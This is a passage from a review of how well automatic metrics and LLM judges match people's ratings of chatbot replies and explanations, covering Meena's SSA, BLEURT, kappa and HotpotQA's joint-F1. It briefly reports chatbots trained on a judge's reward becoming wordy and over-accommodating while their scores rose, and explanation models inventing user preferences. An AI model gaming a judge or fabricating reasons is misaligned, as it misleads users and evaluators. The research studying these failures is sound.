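The table gives the range of error rates for each of three learned metrics across three datasets. DialogRPT was trained on the votes and replies that Reddit comments received. Pang-C relies on the probability that the language model GPT-2 assigns to a reply given its context, and Pang-L relies on a model trained to detect contradictions.

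| Change to the reply | DialogRPT | Pang-C | Pang-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts the conversation | 0.72–0.87 | 0.26–0.51 | 0.29–0.33 |
| Comes from another point or another conversation | 0.13–0.40 | 0.46–0.50 | 0.45–0.54 |
| Starts by repeating what the other speaker just said | 0.89–0.98 | 0.00–0.04 | 0.59–0.74 |
| Is dull, such as "I don't have a good answer to that" | 0.47–0.53 | 0.78–0.90 | 0.67–0.81 |

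DialogRPT failed to penalise most of the contradictions and often gave higher scores to replies that parroted the other speaker. Pang-C, the closest of the three to perplexity, almost never rewarded parroting but failed to penalise most dull replies, probably because stock phrases are easy to predict. A fourth metric, trained on users' satisfaction ratings, gave nearly every conversation the same score, which Khalid and Lee attribute to the very uneven ratings in its training data.

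The program that altered the conversations may have caused some of these errors. Khalid and Lee checked 250 altered conversations by hand and found that the changes had worked as intended in 84% of them. Faulty test cases could explain some of the lower error rates, but not DialogRPT's record on contradictions. The metrics tended to do best on what their developers had trained them for, so a good result on one kind of fault is weak evidence of how a metric will do on others.

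### Perplexity and the Meena chatbot

Liu and colleagues left perplexity out of their study because researchers compute it for a model over a whole test set, not for each reply, and because chatbots that look up existing replies have no perplexity. In a study four years later, perplexity matched people's ratings far more closely than any of the scores Liu and colleagues had tested.

*Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) presented Meena, a Google chatbot trained on 40 billion words of social media conversation. Crowd workers judged whether each of its replies made sense in context and, if so, whether it was specific to that context. If someone writes "I love tennis", the reply "That's nice" makes sense but would fit dozens of other messages. "Me too, I can't get enough of Roger Federer!" is both sensible and specific. The Sensibleness and Specificity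 Average (SSA) is the mean of the percentage of replies judged sensible and the percentage judged specific.

The specificity question stops evasive chatbots from scoring well. Adiwardana and colleagues built one that replied to every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Crowd workers rated 70% of its replies sensible and none specific, which gave it an SSA of 35%.

*Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything* (Adiwardana and Luong, 2020) compares eight versions of Meena. Crowd workers chatted freely with each version in about 100 conversations and labelled its replies as they went. Versions with lower perplexity on human-written messages had higher SSA, with an R² of 0.93. A straight line through the eight points therefore accounts for 93% of the variation in SSA, equivalent to a correlation of −0.96. When the versions replied to 1,477 fixed conversation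 openings instead, the R² was 0.94. The version with the lowest perplexity, 10.2, had an SSA of 72%, compared with 86% for people talking to each other.

Each of the eight points is an average over hundreds of replies, whereas Liu and colleagues correlated scores with ratings of single replies. Averaging removes much of the noise, so the two results do not conflict. But no one can use Meena's result to tell which of two replies is better.

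The comparison was also narrow because all eight versions were trained on the same conversations and chose replies in the same way, by generating 20 candidates and keeping the one to which the model assigned the highest probability. The versions differed in features such as the number of layers, the length of training and the type of transformer. Among versions this similar, perplexity may mainly measure how well each one learned from the training conversations. The result does not establish that perplexity can rank chatbots with different training data or designs.

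Adiwardana and colleagues also showed that SSA depends on more than perplexity. They raised Meena's SSA from 72% to 79%, closing half the gap to human conversation, by changing how it selected words and adding a rule against repetition. Neither change affected the underlying model's perplexity. They cautioned that the trend might not continue at lower perplexities, and that their fixed openings were mostly small talk.

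Their paper also gives a reason not to judge a reply by its own perplexity, because a model that predicts people's messages well can still give its highest probabilities to poor replies. When they asked Meena "Why do you like the ocean?" and searched for its most probable replies, they got "I don't like the ocean. I love the ocean." and several near copies. Replies drawn at random had much lower probabilities, but they mentioned snorkelling, a degree in marine biology and a childhood in the desert.

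Newer evidence suggests that better prediction of human replies makes for better conversation. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a small language model to give higher probability to the real next line of everyday conversations, which lowers its perplexity. Two annotators compared its replies with the real ones without knowing which was which. They preferred the model's reply 36.5% of the time before training and 47% afterwards. A version that reasoned before replying reached almost 50%, about the rate expected if the annotators could not tell the difference.

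### From good replies to good explanations

In *A multi-component framework for the analysis and design of explainable artificial intelligence*, Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2020) apply the Meena paper's result to explanations. They reject BLEU and ROUGE for explanations for the same reason that Liu and colleagues rejected them for chat. They present SSA as a proposal for measuring the quality of explanations, although Adiwardana and colleagues had used it only on chat. Because SSA correlates with perplexity, they suggest that perplexity could serve as "a reasonable approximation of human evaluation" for systems that explain themselves in text. They add that the idea is "not ideal" and that no experiments on explanations support it.

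The suggestion requires low perplexity to correlate with high SSA, and high SSA to correlate with a better understanding of the model. Adiwardana and colleagues measured only the first correlation, for eight versions of one chatbot. Their crowd workers judged whether replies were sensible and specific, but nobody tested whether the workers had come to understand Meena.

In the loan example, the chatbot's remark that the applicant's debt payments are too high would pass both questions, even though it gives the wrong reason for the refusal. It makes sense as an answer to "Why was I refused?" and is specific to the applicant's case. The crowd workers who rated Meena were told to reject replies that were factually wrong, but someone who sees only the conversation can't know that the bank's model gives debt almost no weight.

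Even a very strong correlation between perplexity and SSA would not settle the matter. Let r₁ be the correlation between low perplexity and SSA, and r₂ the correlation between SSA and understanding. If researchers measured all three on the same systems, the correlation between low perplexity and understanding would have to lie in the range

r₁r₂ ± √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

The actual value of r₂ is unknown. If it is a modest 0.25, and r₁ is Meena's 0.96, the correlation between perplexity and understanding could be anywhere from about 0 to 0.5. Low perplexity could then be unrelated to understanding, even though it tracks SSA almost perfectly.

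It is also unclear which text to compute perplexity on. Meena's was computed on messages that people had written. For a system that explains loan decisions, the equivalent would be explanations written by loan officers. A low perplexity would then show that the system had learned how officers justify refusals, whether or not the bank's model uses the same reasons. Perplexity could instead be computed on the system's own explanations, but then empty or repetitive text can score well, as Cedro and Martens later found with templates.

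Atakishiyev and colleagues give a better criterion in the same paper. They write that the quality of an explanation depends on the recipient's background and goals, and that evaluation rests on how recipients confirm their own understanding. Perplexity is calculated without any information about the recipient's background, goals or understanding.

### Language models as judges of conversation

Many researchers now use LLM judges to rate conversations. *SIT-Eval* (2026), which introduces a method for testing AI tutors, traces the practice to Zheng and colleagues. In 2023 they found that GPT-4's verdicts matched people's preferences well on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers. They also found that GPT-4 favoured long answers and answers it had written.

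Developers of new benchmarks often check their LLM judge against people before relying on it. For ratings, they commonly report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If a judge and a person each pass half of all conversations, they will agree on 50% by chance. Kappa corrects for this, so 84% agreement gives a kappa of 0.68. For ratings on a scale, weighted kappa counts near misses as partial agreement.

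Among recent benchmarks, *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025) covers spoken dialogue, and its judges check replies against written criteria. *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026) tests coding assistants that converse with their users, *MultiTalk* (2026) tests speech models in conversations with several people, and *ToolTurns* (2026) tests assistants that carry out requests with software tools.

| Benchmark | What the judge rated | Agreement with people |
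|---|---|---|
| *Audio MultiChallenge* | Whether replies met written criteria | κ = 0.77 to 0.87 for six judges |
| *Dialogue SWE-Bench* | Naturalness | κ = 0.70 |
| | Coherence | κ = 0.51 |
| *ToolTurns* | Whether the task succeeded | κ = 0.68 |
| | Five aspects of dialogue quality | κ = 0.53 |
| *MultiTalk* | Three groups of conversation measures | Spearman's rho = 0.73 to 0.89 for two judges |

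These figures are far better than the 2016 correlations, though the tasks and statistics differ. Agreement was highest where the judge had concrete criteria to check and lower for qualities of a whole conversation, such as coherence. Ranking systems was again easier than rating single conversations. In *Dialogue SWE-Bench*, the judge ranked pairs of systems in the same order as people 84% of the time for coherence and every time for naturalness.

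*Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) reports less favourable results from hundreds of conversations written for the study by professional script writers, such as one in which a chef guides a beginner through a recipe. Language models proposed the next line at each point, and five annotators compared each proposal with the writer's own line. Neither the older metrics nor individual LLM judges correlated reliably with these ratings, although a learned combination of judges improved the correlation by about 30%. The conversations had no single right outcome, so the judges may have had less to check than they would with a list of criteria.

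A judge that agrees with people can also stop doing so once developers train a model to raise its scores. Gandhi and colleagues trained some versions of their chatbot using an LLM judge's scores as the reward, where the judge rated how well a reply matched the meaning and content of the real one. The scores rose throughout training, but these versions never won in the comparison with real replies, and they had become wordy and over-accommodating. The judge was as small as the model being trained, so a stronger judge might have been harder to exploit.

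A conversation can get high ratings without helping the user. In *ToolTurns*, the ranking of assistants by dialogue quality had a correlation of only 0.23 with their ranking by completed tasks. A conversation can also help the user understand the model, but these protocols do not appear to measure that. Subasic and colleagues asked their annotators about content, style and reasonableness, and *Dialogue SWE-Bench* asked about naturalness and coherence. Neither asked whether someone who had talked to the system could predict what it would do next. Other current protocols may ask this, but answering it directly requires testing the users, and an LLM judge has only the transcript.

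## Comparing the scores with people's ratings of explanations

Liu and colleagues had advised researchers to check a metric against human judgement on every new task. *A Study of Automatic Metrics for the Evaluation of Natural Language Explanations* (Clinciu, Eshghi and Hastie, 2021) did this for explanations, using three diagrams that a reader can take in at a glance.

The diagrams were Bayesian networks, in which arrows show what influences what. In the first, a burglary or an earthquake can set off an alarm. In the second, cloudy weather affects both rain and a sprinkler, and either can wet the grass. In the third, the harvest and a subsidy affect a product's cost, which affects whether anyone buys it.

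Eighty-five people explained the diagrams in their own words. A second group, 56 people after screening, rated the explanations from 1 to 7 for informativeness (how relevant the information is) and clarity (how clear the meaning is). Each rater saw the diagram and a short story about the situation, and rated five explanations per diagram. Clinciu and colleagues used explanations with top marks for both qualities as reference texts. They then compared the automatic scores with the median ratings of 142 explanations, using Spearman's rho.

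| Score | Informativeness | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| BLEU-2 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| METEOR | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| BERTScore | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| BLEURT | 0.39 | 0.34 |

The two embedding-based scores correlated slightly better with people's ratings than the other scores did. With 142 explanations, BLEURT's true correlation with informativeness could plausibly be from about 0.24 to 0.52, so its lead over BLEU-2 may be due to chance. BLEURT's correlation also varied by diagram, from 0.25 for the alarm to 0.58 for the harvest.

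People's ratings of informativeness and clarity had a correlation of 0.82. The same people gave both ratings for each text, so a single overall impression may have shaped both. If so, BLEURT's correlation of 0.39 reflects that impression as much as the information in the text.

### The alarm and the harvest

Individual explanations show how the scores go wrong. The third row describes a two-sentence explanation of the harvest diagram that gives examples of what could affect the cost.

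| Explanation | Informativeness | Clarity | BLEU-1 | BERTScore | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The alarm is triggered by a burglary or an earthquake." | 7 | 7 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| "The harvest and subsidy contribute to the cost, cost then buys??" | 2 | 1.5 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Full account of the harvest diagram | 7 | 7 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| "The grass is getting wet." | 1.5 | 7 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.16 |

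BLEU-1 ranks the garbled harvest sentence above the alarm sentence, which people gave top marks, but these two had different reference texts. It also ranks the garbled sentence above the full account of the harvest, which had the same references. The garbled sentence strings together all four labels from the diagram, and a good reference text is likely to contain the same words. BERTScore gives both harvest explanations 0.20, and only BLEURT clearly separates them.

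### How far the result extends

Raters often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha measures their agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha was 0.38 for informativeness and 0.32 for clarity, which Clinciu and colleagues describe as fair to moderate. No score can match such noisy ratings perfectly, but noise does not explain the whole shortfall. If alpha is roughly the reliability of one rater, the average of three raters has a reliability of 3 × 0.38 / (1 + 2 × 0.38), or 0.65. A perfect measure of informativeness would then correlate with that average at about √0.65, or 0.8, which is twice the correlation BLEURT reached.

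Agreement would have been lower still if Clinciu and colleagues had kept the disputed explanations. They counted ratings of 5 or more as good and the rest as bad, and removed any explanation whose numbers of good and bad ratings differed by one or less. An explanation with three ratings therefore stayed only if all three were good or all three were bad. The correlations cover only explanations on which people largely agreed, and a score may do worse on the others.

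The choice of references probably also made the scores agree more closely with the ratings. The same ratings were used to pick the reference texts and to test the scores, so the scores measured similarity to texts these raters already liked. A developer with a new system usually has no such ratings for choosing references.

People also wrote the explanations, and the bad ones were mostly garbled or lazy. A language model is more likely to write a fluent explanation that is wrong about the model it is explaining, and the study provides little evidence of how the scores rate such explanations. Unlike the loan applicant, the study's raters could check whether an explanation was true, because the diagram in front of them was the whole model.

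### Scoring higher than people

Camburu and colleagues stopped using BLEU after testing it on one model. Their paper also describes two other models, which write the explanation first and then use it to choose the label. One has an attention mechanism, which lets the network focus on different input words as it writes. The table compares all three models with people. Camburu and colleagues graded the people's explanations in a separate sample of 1,000.

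| Source of the explanations | BLEU (0 to 100) | Perplexity | Correct when checked by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that chooses a label, then explains it | 22.40 | 10.58 | 35% |
| Model that explains first | 24.14 | 8.95 | 50% |
| Model that explains first, with attention | 27.58 | 6.1 | 64% |
| People | 22.51 | | about 90% |

BLEU and perplexity both ranked the three models in the same order as the hand check. This is weak evidence, because three models can be ranked in only six ways. But it fits the pattern from translation and chat, where averages over whole systems were more reliable than scores for single texts.

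When people are included, BLEU no longer ranks the explanations correctly. It placed both of the newer models above people, even though people's explanations were correct far more often. This is probably because a trained model uses the most common phrasings, while each person words things differently. A developer might therefore use BLEU to choose between similar models, but could not use it to tell whether any of them explained as well as a person.

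Researchers kept using *e-SNLI* without a trusted automatic score. *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023) reports that they draw 50 to 100 human explanations at random and compare them with the system's by hand. With 100 explanations, a result of 50% correct has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so such checks can miss modest improvements.

### Many reasons for one answer

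*e-ViL* (Kayser and colleagues, 2021) made a much larger comparison, using explanations of answers to questions about images. Four models each explained 300 correct answers from each of three datasets. Annotators first answered the question themselves, then said whether the explanation justified the answer, choosing "yes", "weak yes", "weak no" or "no", scored as 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. Three people judged each explanation, and Kayser and colleagues discarded the judgements of those who had answered the question wrongly. This left 3,566 explanations with at least one usable judgement.

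| Score | All | Questions about photos | Statements about photos | Questions about film scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| METEOR | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| BERTScore | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| BLEURT | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.13 |

BERTScore had the highest overall correlation with people's ratings, 0.293. The scores did best on simple questions about photos, where the reason is often obvious, such as that a woman is surfing because she is riding a wave on a surfboard. They did worst on film scenes, where explanations involve more speculation, for example about what would happen if somebody gave a sad man a bottle of wine. The correlations for BLEU and ROUGE-L on film scenes were too small to distinguish from zero.

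Good explanations, like good chat replies, can differ in content as well as wording. Kayser and colleagues give the example of a girl who looks happy in a picture. One explanation might be her smile and another her team's latest goal, and both could be correct. An embedding-based score can recognise a paraphrase, but these explanations give different reasons, so neither is a paraphrase of the other.

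METEOR had the lowest correlation with informativeness in Clinciu and colleagues' study but nearly the highest overall correlation in Kayser and colleagues', while BLEURT fell from first to third. Developers therefore can't tell from either study which score to trust on a new kind of explanation. Human evaluation was too expensive for Kayser and colleagues to use in tuning their models, so they chose the settings with a combination of BERTScore, ROUGE-L, METEOR and two other scores, all of which turned out to predict people's ratings poorly.

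### Good grammar and missing reasons

Li, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Explanation Regeneration via Information Bottleneck*, had three annotators rate five qualities of explanations separately, on a scale from 1 to 3. Separate ratings can show which qualities a score reflects, while a single rating of whether an explanation justifies an answer cannot. Part of their data came from ECQA, a collection of common-sense questions with human-written explanations. In one example, the question is what helps someone be a good teacher, and the answer is "interested students". A language model's explanation began sensibly but went off topic with "I am an old teacher".

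Li and colleagues sorted the ECQA explanations by BLEU and BERTScore and looked at how people's ratings changed as the scores rose. Grammar ratings rose with both scores. Ratings of sufficiency (whether the explanation gives enough reason for the answer) and conciseness did not track either score well. Many explanations with low BLEU scores got good ratings, and BERTScore had the same problem to a lesser degree.

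They had also developed a method that refines a language model's explanations by removing irrelevant material and adding missing reasons. The averages for four methods show how the mismatch could affect a developer.

| Method | BLEU-1 (0 to 100) | BERTScore (0 to 100) | Grammar | Sufficiency | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model trained on ECQA | 27.79 | 87.67 | 2.94 | 2.40 | 1.84 |
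| Phrases extracted from a larger model's text | 14.47 | 84.75 | 1.95 | 1.57 | 1.75 |
| The larger model's text, unedited | 14.31 | 84.38 | 2.88 | 2.02 | 1.73 |
| The same text, refined | 13.12 | 85.02 | 2.97 | 2.17 | 2.59 |

The trained model had the highest BLEU score and the highest sufficiency rating. But the BLEU scores ranked the other three models in the opposite order from their ratings for both sufficiency and grammar, so even BLEU's link with grammar did not hold for these averages. Refining the text improved all five ratings, including factual accuracy and new information, but lowered the BLEU score, so a developer who relied on BLEU would have rejected the improvement. BERTScore rose, but by less than one point.

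### LLM judges of explanations

An LLM judge needs no reference text, and researchers can tell it which quality to rate. Domnich, Välja and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, tested LLM judges on counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have to change for a model to decide differently. They wrote 30 explanations, some sensible and some deliberately poor, such as advice to change one's age. After excluding 10 of 206 respondents, they averaged the others' ratings of eight qualities and sorted the averages into low, medium and high.

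GPT-4 chose the right category 63% of the time without any training on the ratings, compared with 33% for guessing. Llama 3 70B, an open model, reached 85% after training on part of the ratings, and 81% when tested on six explanations it had not seen. But six is a small test set, and accuracy varied widely between qualities. It was 100% for understandability, where the ratings hardly varied because all 30 explanations were clearly worded. For trust it was 50%, no better than before training. Trust is the closest of the eight qualities to a prediction of what the model would do, because respondents rated it by whether they believed the suggested changes would bring about the desired outcome.

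*Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with people as judges of explanations of a model that identifies iris species. One method, LIME, listed how much each petal or sepal measurement contributed to the prediction. Another showed similar flowers from the training data. A third condition gave no explanation. Thirty-eight people rated understandability, satisfaction, completeness, usefulness and trustworthiness, and GPT-4o and Mistral did the same in 38 runs each.

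People and both judges gave the lowest ratings when there was no explanation. Neither judge's understandability ratings differed significantly from people's for either method. On the other four qualities, GPT-4o's average ratings differed from people's for the similar flowers, and Mistral's differed for LIME. Both judges also rated one method significantly above the other on these qualities, but people did not. Wang and colleagues concluded that the judges were not ready to replace people.

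### Agreement on invented reasons

*The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 judges on explanations of film recommendations. The recommender finds a film by following links in a database, for example from a film the user has watched, through a shared genre, to a new one. A language model wrote the explanations. In some conditions it received the actual path through the database, and in others only the user's viewing history. When it received nothing about the user, it made up a history or a favourite genre.

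A group of 216 people rated 100 of the explanations, on a scale from 1 to 5, for qualities such as transparency and satisfaction.

| What the writing model knew, besides the film's title | People's average | Judges' average |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user or the path; told to write for a lay user and increase transparency | 3.63 | 3.55 |
| Viewing history, with the same two instructions | 3.57 | 3.54 |
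| Viewing history, told to write for a lay user | 3.50 | 3.47 |
| Viewing history only | 3.49 | 3.58 |
| The actual path | 3.12 | 2.61 |

The explanations in the last row were the only ones that could give the recommender's real reason, and both people and judges rated them lowest. They were also the shortest, averaging about 28 words, and both groups tended to prefer longer texts, so length may account for much of the difference. People were rating recommendations made for someone else, so they could not easily spot an invented preference. Whatever the cause, the judges' agreement with people included a shared preference for explanations that could not be faithful.

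Among the judges, a version of Grok agreed best with people, with an alpha of 0.45 and a Kendall's tau of 0.41. People agreed with one another much less, with alphas from 0.04 to 0.11, so Grok's figures presumably compare its ratings with people's average ratings. Larger judges generally did better than small ones. The proprietary models tested, including this version of Grok, were fast, inexpensive ones, and stronger models might agree more closely with people.

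### Which qualities, and which people

As with conversations, judges tend to do better on qualities that they can check against something definite. *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026) compared judges' ratings of 24 explanations of software failures with those of 12 people. The judges agreed well with the people on whether an explanation identified the cause and suggested a useful action. They agreed less on brevity, where the people also disagreed with each other more than on the other criteria.

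*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) is about explanations of circuits, the parts of a model's network that carry out a particular task. Agreement between judges and annotators, measured by kappa, was 0.86 on whether the explanation got the task right and 0.75 on the quality of its description. It was only 0.48 on whether the plan for testing the explanation was sound, and the annotators also agreed less with each other on this.

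Explanations of expert material can be even harder to judge. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), judges assessed passages extracted from human rights cases to explain a model's predicted outcomes. Their agreement with a legal expert was fair at best, with kappas between 0.2 and 0.4, and these values were uncertain because there were only 30 documents.

A judge's agreement with people also depends on which people rate the text. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) shows this using summaries that both experts and crowd workers had rated. One judge had a correlation of 0.55 with the experts and 0.04 with the crowd workers. Using a judge 64 times larger did not eliminate the difference, and the experts' ratings predicted the crowd workers' ratings no better than the judge did.

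No judge could have satisfied both groups. If two sets of ratings are unrelated, a judge's correlations with them, r₁ and r₂, must satisfy

r₁² + r₂² ≤ 1

A correlation of 0.9 with the experts' ratings would therefore limit the correlation with the crowd's ratings to about 0.44. Both groups rated summaries, but explanations also have expert and lay readers. A loan officer and a refused applicant may want different things from the same explanation, so a judge that agrees with one may not predict the other's ratings well.

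Some researchers ask a judge to write out its reasons before giving a rating, which can make its ratings correlate better with people's. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) reviews studies of this practice and notes that none tested whether the reasons reflected how the judge reached its rating, so the reasons may only be plausible.

LLM judges probably come closer to people's ratings than the older scores do, especially on concrete criteria. How much closer is uncertain, because neither Domnich and colleagues nor Wardatzky and colleagues tested BLEU or BLEURT on the same explanations. Also, a tau of 0.41 with ratings averaged over many people is not directly comparable with a Spearman's rho of 0.39 with the median of a few people's ratings. LLM judges still differ from people, and the difference is largest for some of the qualities that matter most to someone trying to predict the model.

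### If a score matched the ratings perfectly

A judge that matched people's ratings of the film explanations perfectly would also rate the invented reasons higher than the real one. It would be a valid measure of perceived quality only, since people are the best authority on whether a text seems clear or satisfying to them. Perceived quality is still worth measuring because users may ignore an explanation they find confusing.

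But when people rate their understanding, they are still reporting an impression. Wardatzky and colleagues' 14 judges gave the statement "The explanation helps me understand why I saw this recommendation" an average of 4.17 out of 5 across 18 kinds of explanation, the highest of any statement. For 11 of the 18 kinds, the model that wrote the explanations had no information about why the recommender had chosen the film.

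Kunz, Jirénius and colleagues (2022), in *Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility*, directly compared ratings of explanations with their usefulness, although to a program rather than a person. Two models wrote explanations for ECQA questions. Three of the researchers judged that 28.5% of the first model's explanations gave a valid line of reasoning, compared with 10.7% of the second's. The first model also had the higher BERTScore, 0.31 to 0.25. The researchers then trained one classifier per model to choose answers with the help of that model's explanations. The classifiers were right 46.0% of the time with the first model's explanations and 46.8% with the second's.

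Raters also preferred the explanations that scored higher, but those explanations were no more useful to the classifier. They might have helped people more than they helped the classifier, but the ratings could not show that. To find out, Kunz and colleagues would have had to give people the questions and count how many they got right with each set of explanations.

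## What happened on a public leaderboard for explanations

Each study of explanations described so far checked the scores once, on a fixed set of texts. A leaderboard allows a harder test, because developers can see the score and build their next system to raise it.

One such leaderboard ranks systems on HotpotQA, a collection of about 113,000 questions about Wikipedia. For *HotpotQA*, Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) had crowd workers read paragraphs from two articles, write a question that required both, and mark the sentences needed to answer it, called supporting facts. In one version of the task, a system receives the question and ten paragraphs, eight of them irrelevant. It must answer the question and select the supporting facts, and its selection serves as the explanation. The question about the desert around Ghanzi comes from this collection.

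### How joint-F1 combines the answer and the explanation

The leaderboard ranks systems by joint-F1, which measures overlap with both the crowd workers' answer and their supporting facts. Yang and colleagues calculate precision and recall once for the words of the answer and once for the selected sentences. They multiply the two precisions and the two recalls, then combine the results:

P = P(answer) × P(facts)

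R = R(answer) × R(facts)

joint-F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose a system correctly answers "900,000 km²" but selects the sentence that places Ghanzi in the Kalahari and an irrelevant one about the size of Ghanzi. The answer has a precision and recall of 1. Half of the selected sentences are correct, and the system has found half of the supporting facts, so P, R and joint-F1 are all 0.5. The leaderboard averages joint-F1 over all test questions.

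| Answer | Selected sentences | Joint-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 900,000 km² | Ghanzi's location, the Kalahari's size | 1 |
| 900,000 km² | The Kalahari's size | 0.67 |
| 900,000 km² | Ghanzi's location | 0.67 |
| 900,000 km² | Ghanzi's location, an irrelevant sentence | 0.50 |
| 900,000 | Ghanzi's location, an irrelevant sentence | 0.33 |
| Botswana | Ghanzi's location, the Kalahari's size | 0 |

Selecting only the sentence on Ghanzi's location gets the same score as selecting only the sentence on the Kalahari's size, although a reader who sees only the location cannot check the size. If the model answers "Botswana", the score is 0 even if it selects both correct sentences, although those sentences would let a reader spot the mistake immediately.

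A system can also increase its overlap by always choosing the sentence in the same position. *A Simple Approach to Jointly Rank Passages and Select Relevant Sentences* (2021) reports that 60% of the supporting facts in the training questions were the first sentence of their passage. A system that found the right two passages and always chose their first sentences would therefore recover about 60% of the facts.

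HotpotQA's leaderboard lists joint-F1 on a scale of 0 to 100. The first baseline scored 40.16 in October 2018, and the leading system, from August 2023, scored 77.54. Crowd workers scored 82.55 when Yang and colleagues compared them with one another. *Select, Answer and Explain* (2019), which describes one of the entries, treats the joint scores as the measure of overall performance. The system's developers tuned it on practice questions and submitted the version that did best.

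### Three systems and 40 readers

In *F1 is Not Enough!*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2020) objected that no evidence linked joint-F1 to how well people could use such a system. They compared an existing system with two modified versions. The first chose its answer using only the sentences it had selected. Training penalized the second when its answer and explanation did not fit together. Forty participants each judged whether the answers to 25 questions were correct. Each participant saw answers and explanations from either one of the systems or the human annotations.

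| System | Joint-F1 (0 to 100) | Correct judgements, compared with the existing system | Wrong answers accepted, compared with the existing system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing system | 52.5 | | |
| Answers only from selected sentences | 50.7 | 9.2% more | 9.3% fewer |
| Trained with a penalty | 49.7 | 10.8% more | 6.4% fewer |

Joint-F1 ranked the three systems in the reverse order of the participants' success at judging answers. With only three systems, this happens by chance one time in six. The study also compared 19 automatic scores with ten human measures, so chance alone would produce some perfect matches and perfect reversals.

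The same paper proposes two other scores. LocA measures how often the answer appears in the sentences the system selected. FARM reruns the system without those sentences and counts how often its answer changes. The score is lower if removing other sentences also changes the answer. Unlike BLEU, FARM depends on the model being explained. Both scores agreed with some of the human measures, but this evidence again comes from only three systems.

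### Ten entries from the leaderboard

For *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, Schuff and colleagues obtained the predictions of ten submitted systems. They added five synthetic systems, which paired correct or random answers with correct facts, random facts or, in one case, every sentence in the ten paragraphs. Five crowd workers per system, 75 in total, each rated 25 questions from a pool of 100.

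For each question, the workers said whether the answer was correct and rated two statements from 1 to 7. The first, "The explanation helps me to decide if the answer is correct," measured utility. The second, "The explanation helps me to understand how the model came up with its answer," measured consistency. Schuff and colleagues also recorded how long each question took. At the end, the workers filled in a short usability questionnaire and rated their mental effort.

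Most correlations between the automatic scores and the human measures were below 0.5 (Kendall's tau), much as earlier studies had found for free-text explanations. The table gives average ratings for the nine submitted systems that have a joint-F1 on the leaderboard, in order of submission.

| System | Submitted | Joint-F1 | Consistency (1 to 7) | Utility (1 to 7) | Usability (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
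| GRN | March 2019 | 0.58 | 5.4 | 5.8 | 68.3 |
| SAE | August 2019 | 0.63 | 5.9 | 6.3 | 86.7 |
| HGN | September 2019 | 0.71 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 90.0 |
| Longformer | May 2020 | 0.73 | 5.9 | 6.3 | 86.7 |
| IRC | June 2020 | 0.59 | 6.0 | 6.3 | 83.3 |
| AMGN | November 2020 | 0.74 | 5.8 | 5.6 | 86.7 |
| S2G-large | January 2021 | 0.72 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 88.3 |
| Text-CAN | February 2021 | 0.66 | 6.0 | 6.3 | 86.7 |
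| FE2H on ALBERT | January 2022 | 0.77 | 6.3 | 6.2 | 97.5 |

The tau between joint-F1 and these averages is 0.61 for usability, 0.26 for consistency and −0.20 for utility. People therefore tended to find systems with higher joint-F1 more usable, but they did not tend to find those systems' explanations more helpful for checking an answer. These figures are rough because they are based on nine systems.

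The synthetic systems are more informative about utility. The one that gave random answers with correct facts had a joint-F1 of only 0.02 and was rated 2.1 for consistency, but 5.4 for utility. The workers could presumably use the facts to see that the answers were wrong.

Correct answers shown with all the sentences, about 41 per question, had a joint-F1 of 0.12. Their usability rating was 85.8, slightly above the 83.3 for correct answers shown with exactly the right facts, even though workers took 75 seconds per question rather than 41 seconds. But only five people rated each system, on four usability questions, so changing three of those 20 answers by one point would erase the difference.

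### What the factor analysis found

Factor analysis is a way to find a few underlying quantities that could explain why many measurements rise and fall together. If pupils who do well in algebra also do well in geometry, and those who spell well also have good grammar, the analysis might produce a mathematical factor and a linguistic one. A measurement's loading is its correlation with a factor. Schuff and colleagues settled on four factors.

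| Factor | Automatic scores (loading) | Human measures (loading) |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | Four answer scores (0.97 to 0.98) | Perceived correctness (0.80) |
| Supporting facts | Four fact scores (0.82 to 0.97), joint exact match (0.58), joint-F1 (0.55) | None |
| Perceived explanation quality | Joint recall (0.64), LocA (0.56), joint precision (0.53) | Consistency (0.79), usability (0.74), utility (0.63) |
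| Length | Numbers of words and facts (0.95) | None |

Overlap with the reference answer predicted well whether people thought an answer was correct, perhaps partly because some synthetic systems answered at random. Joint-F1 shared no factor with any human rating.

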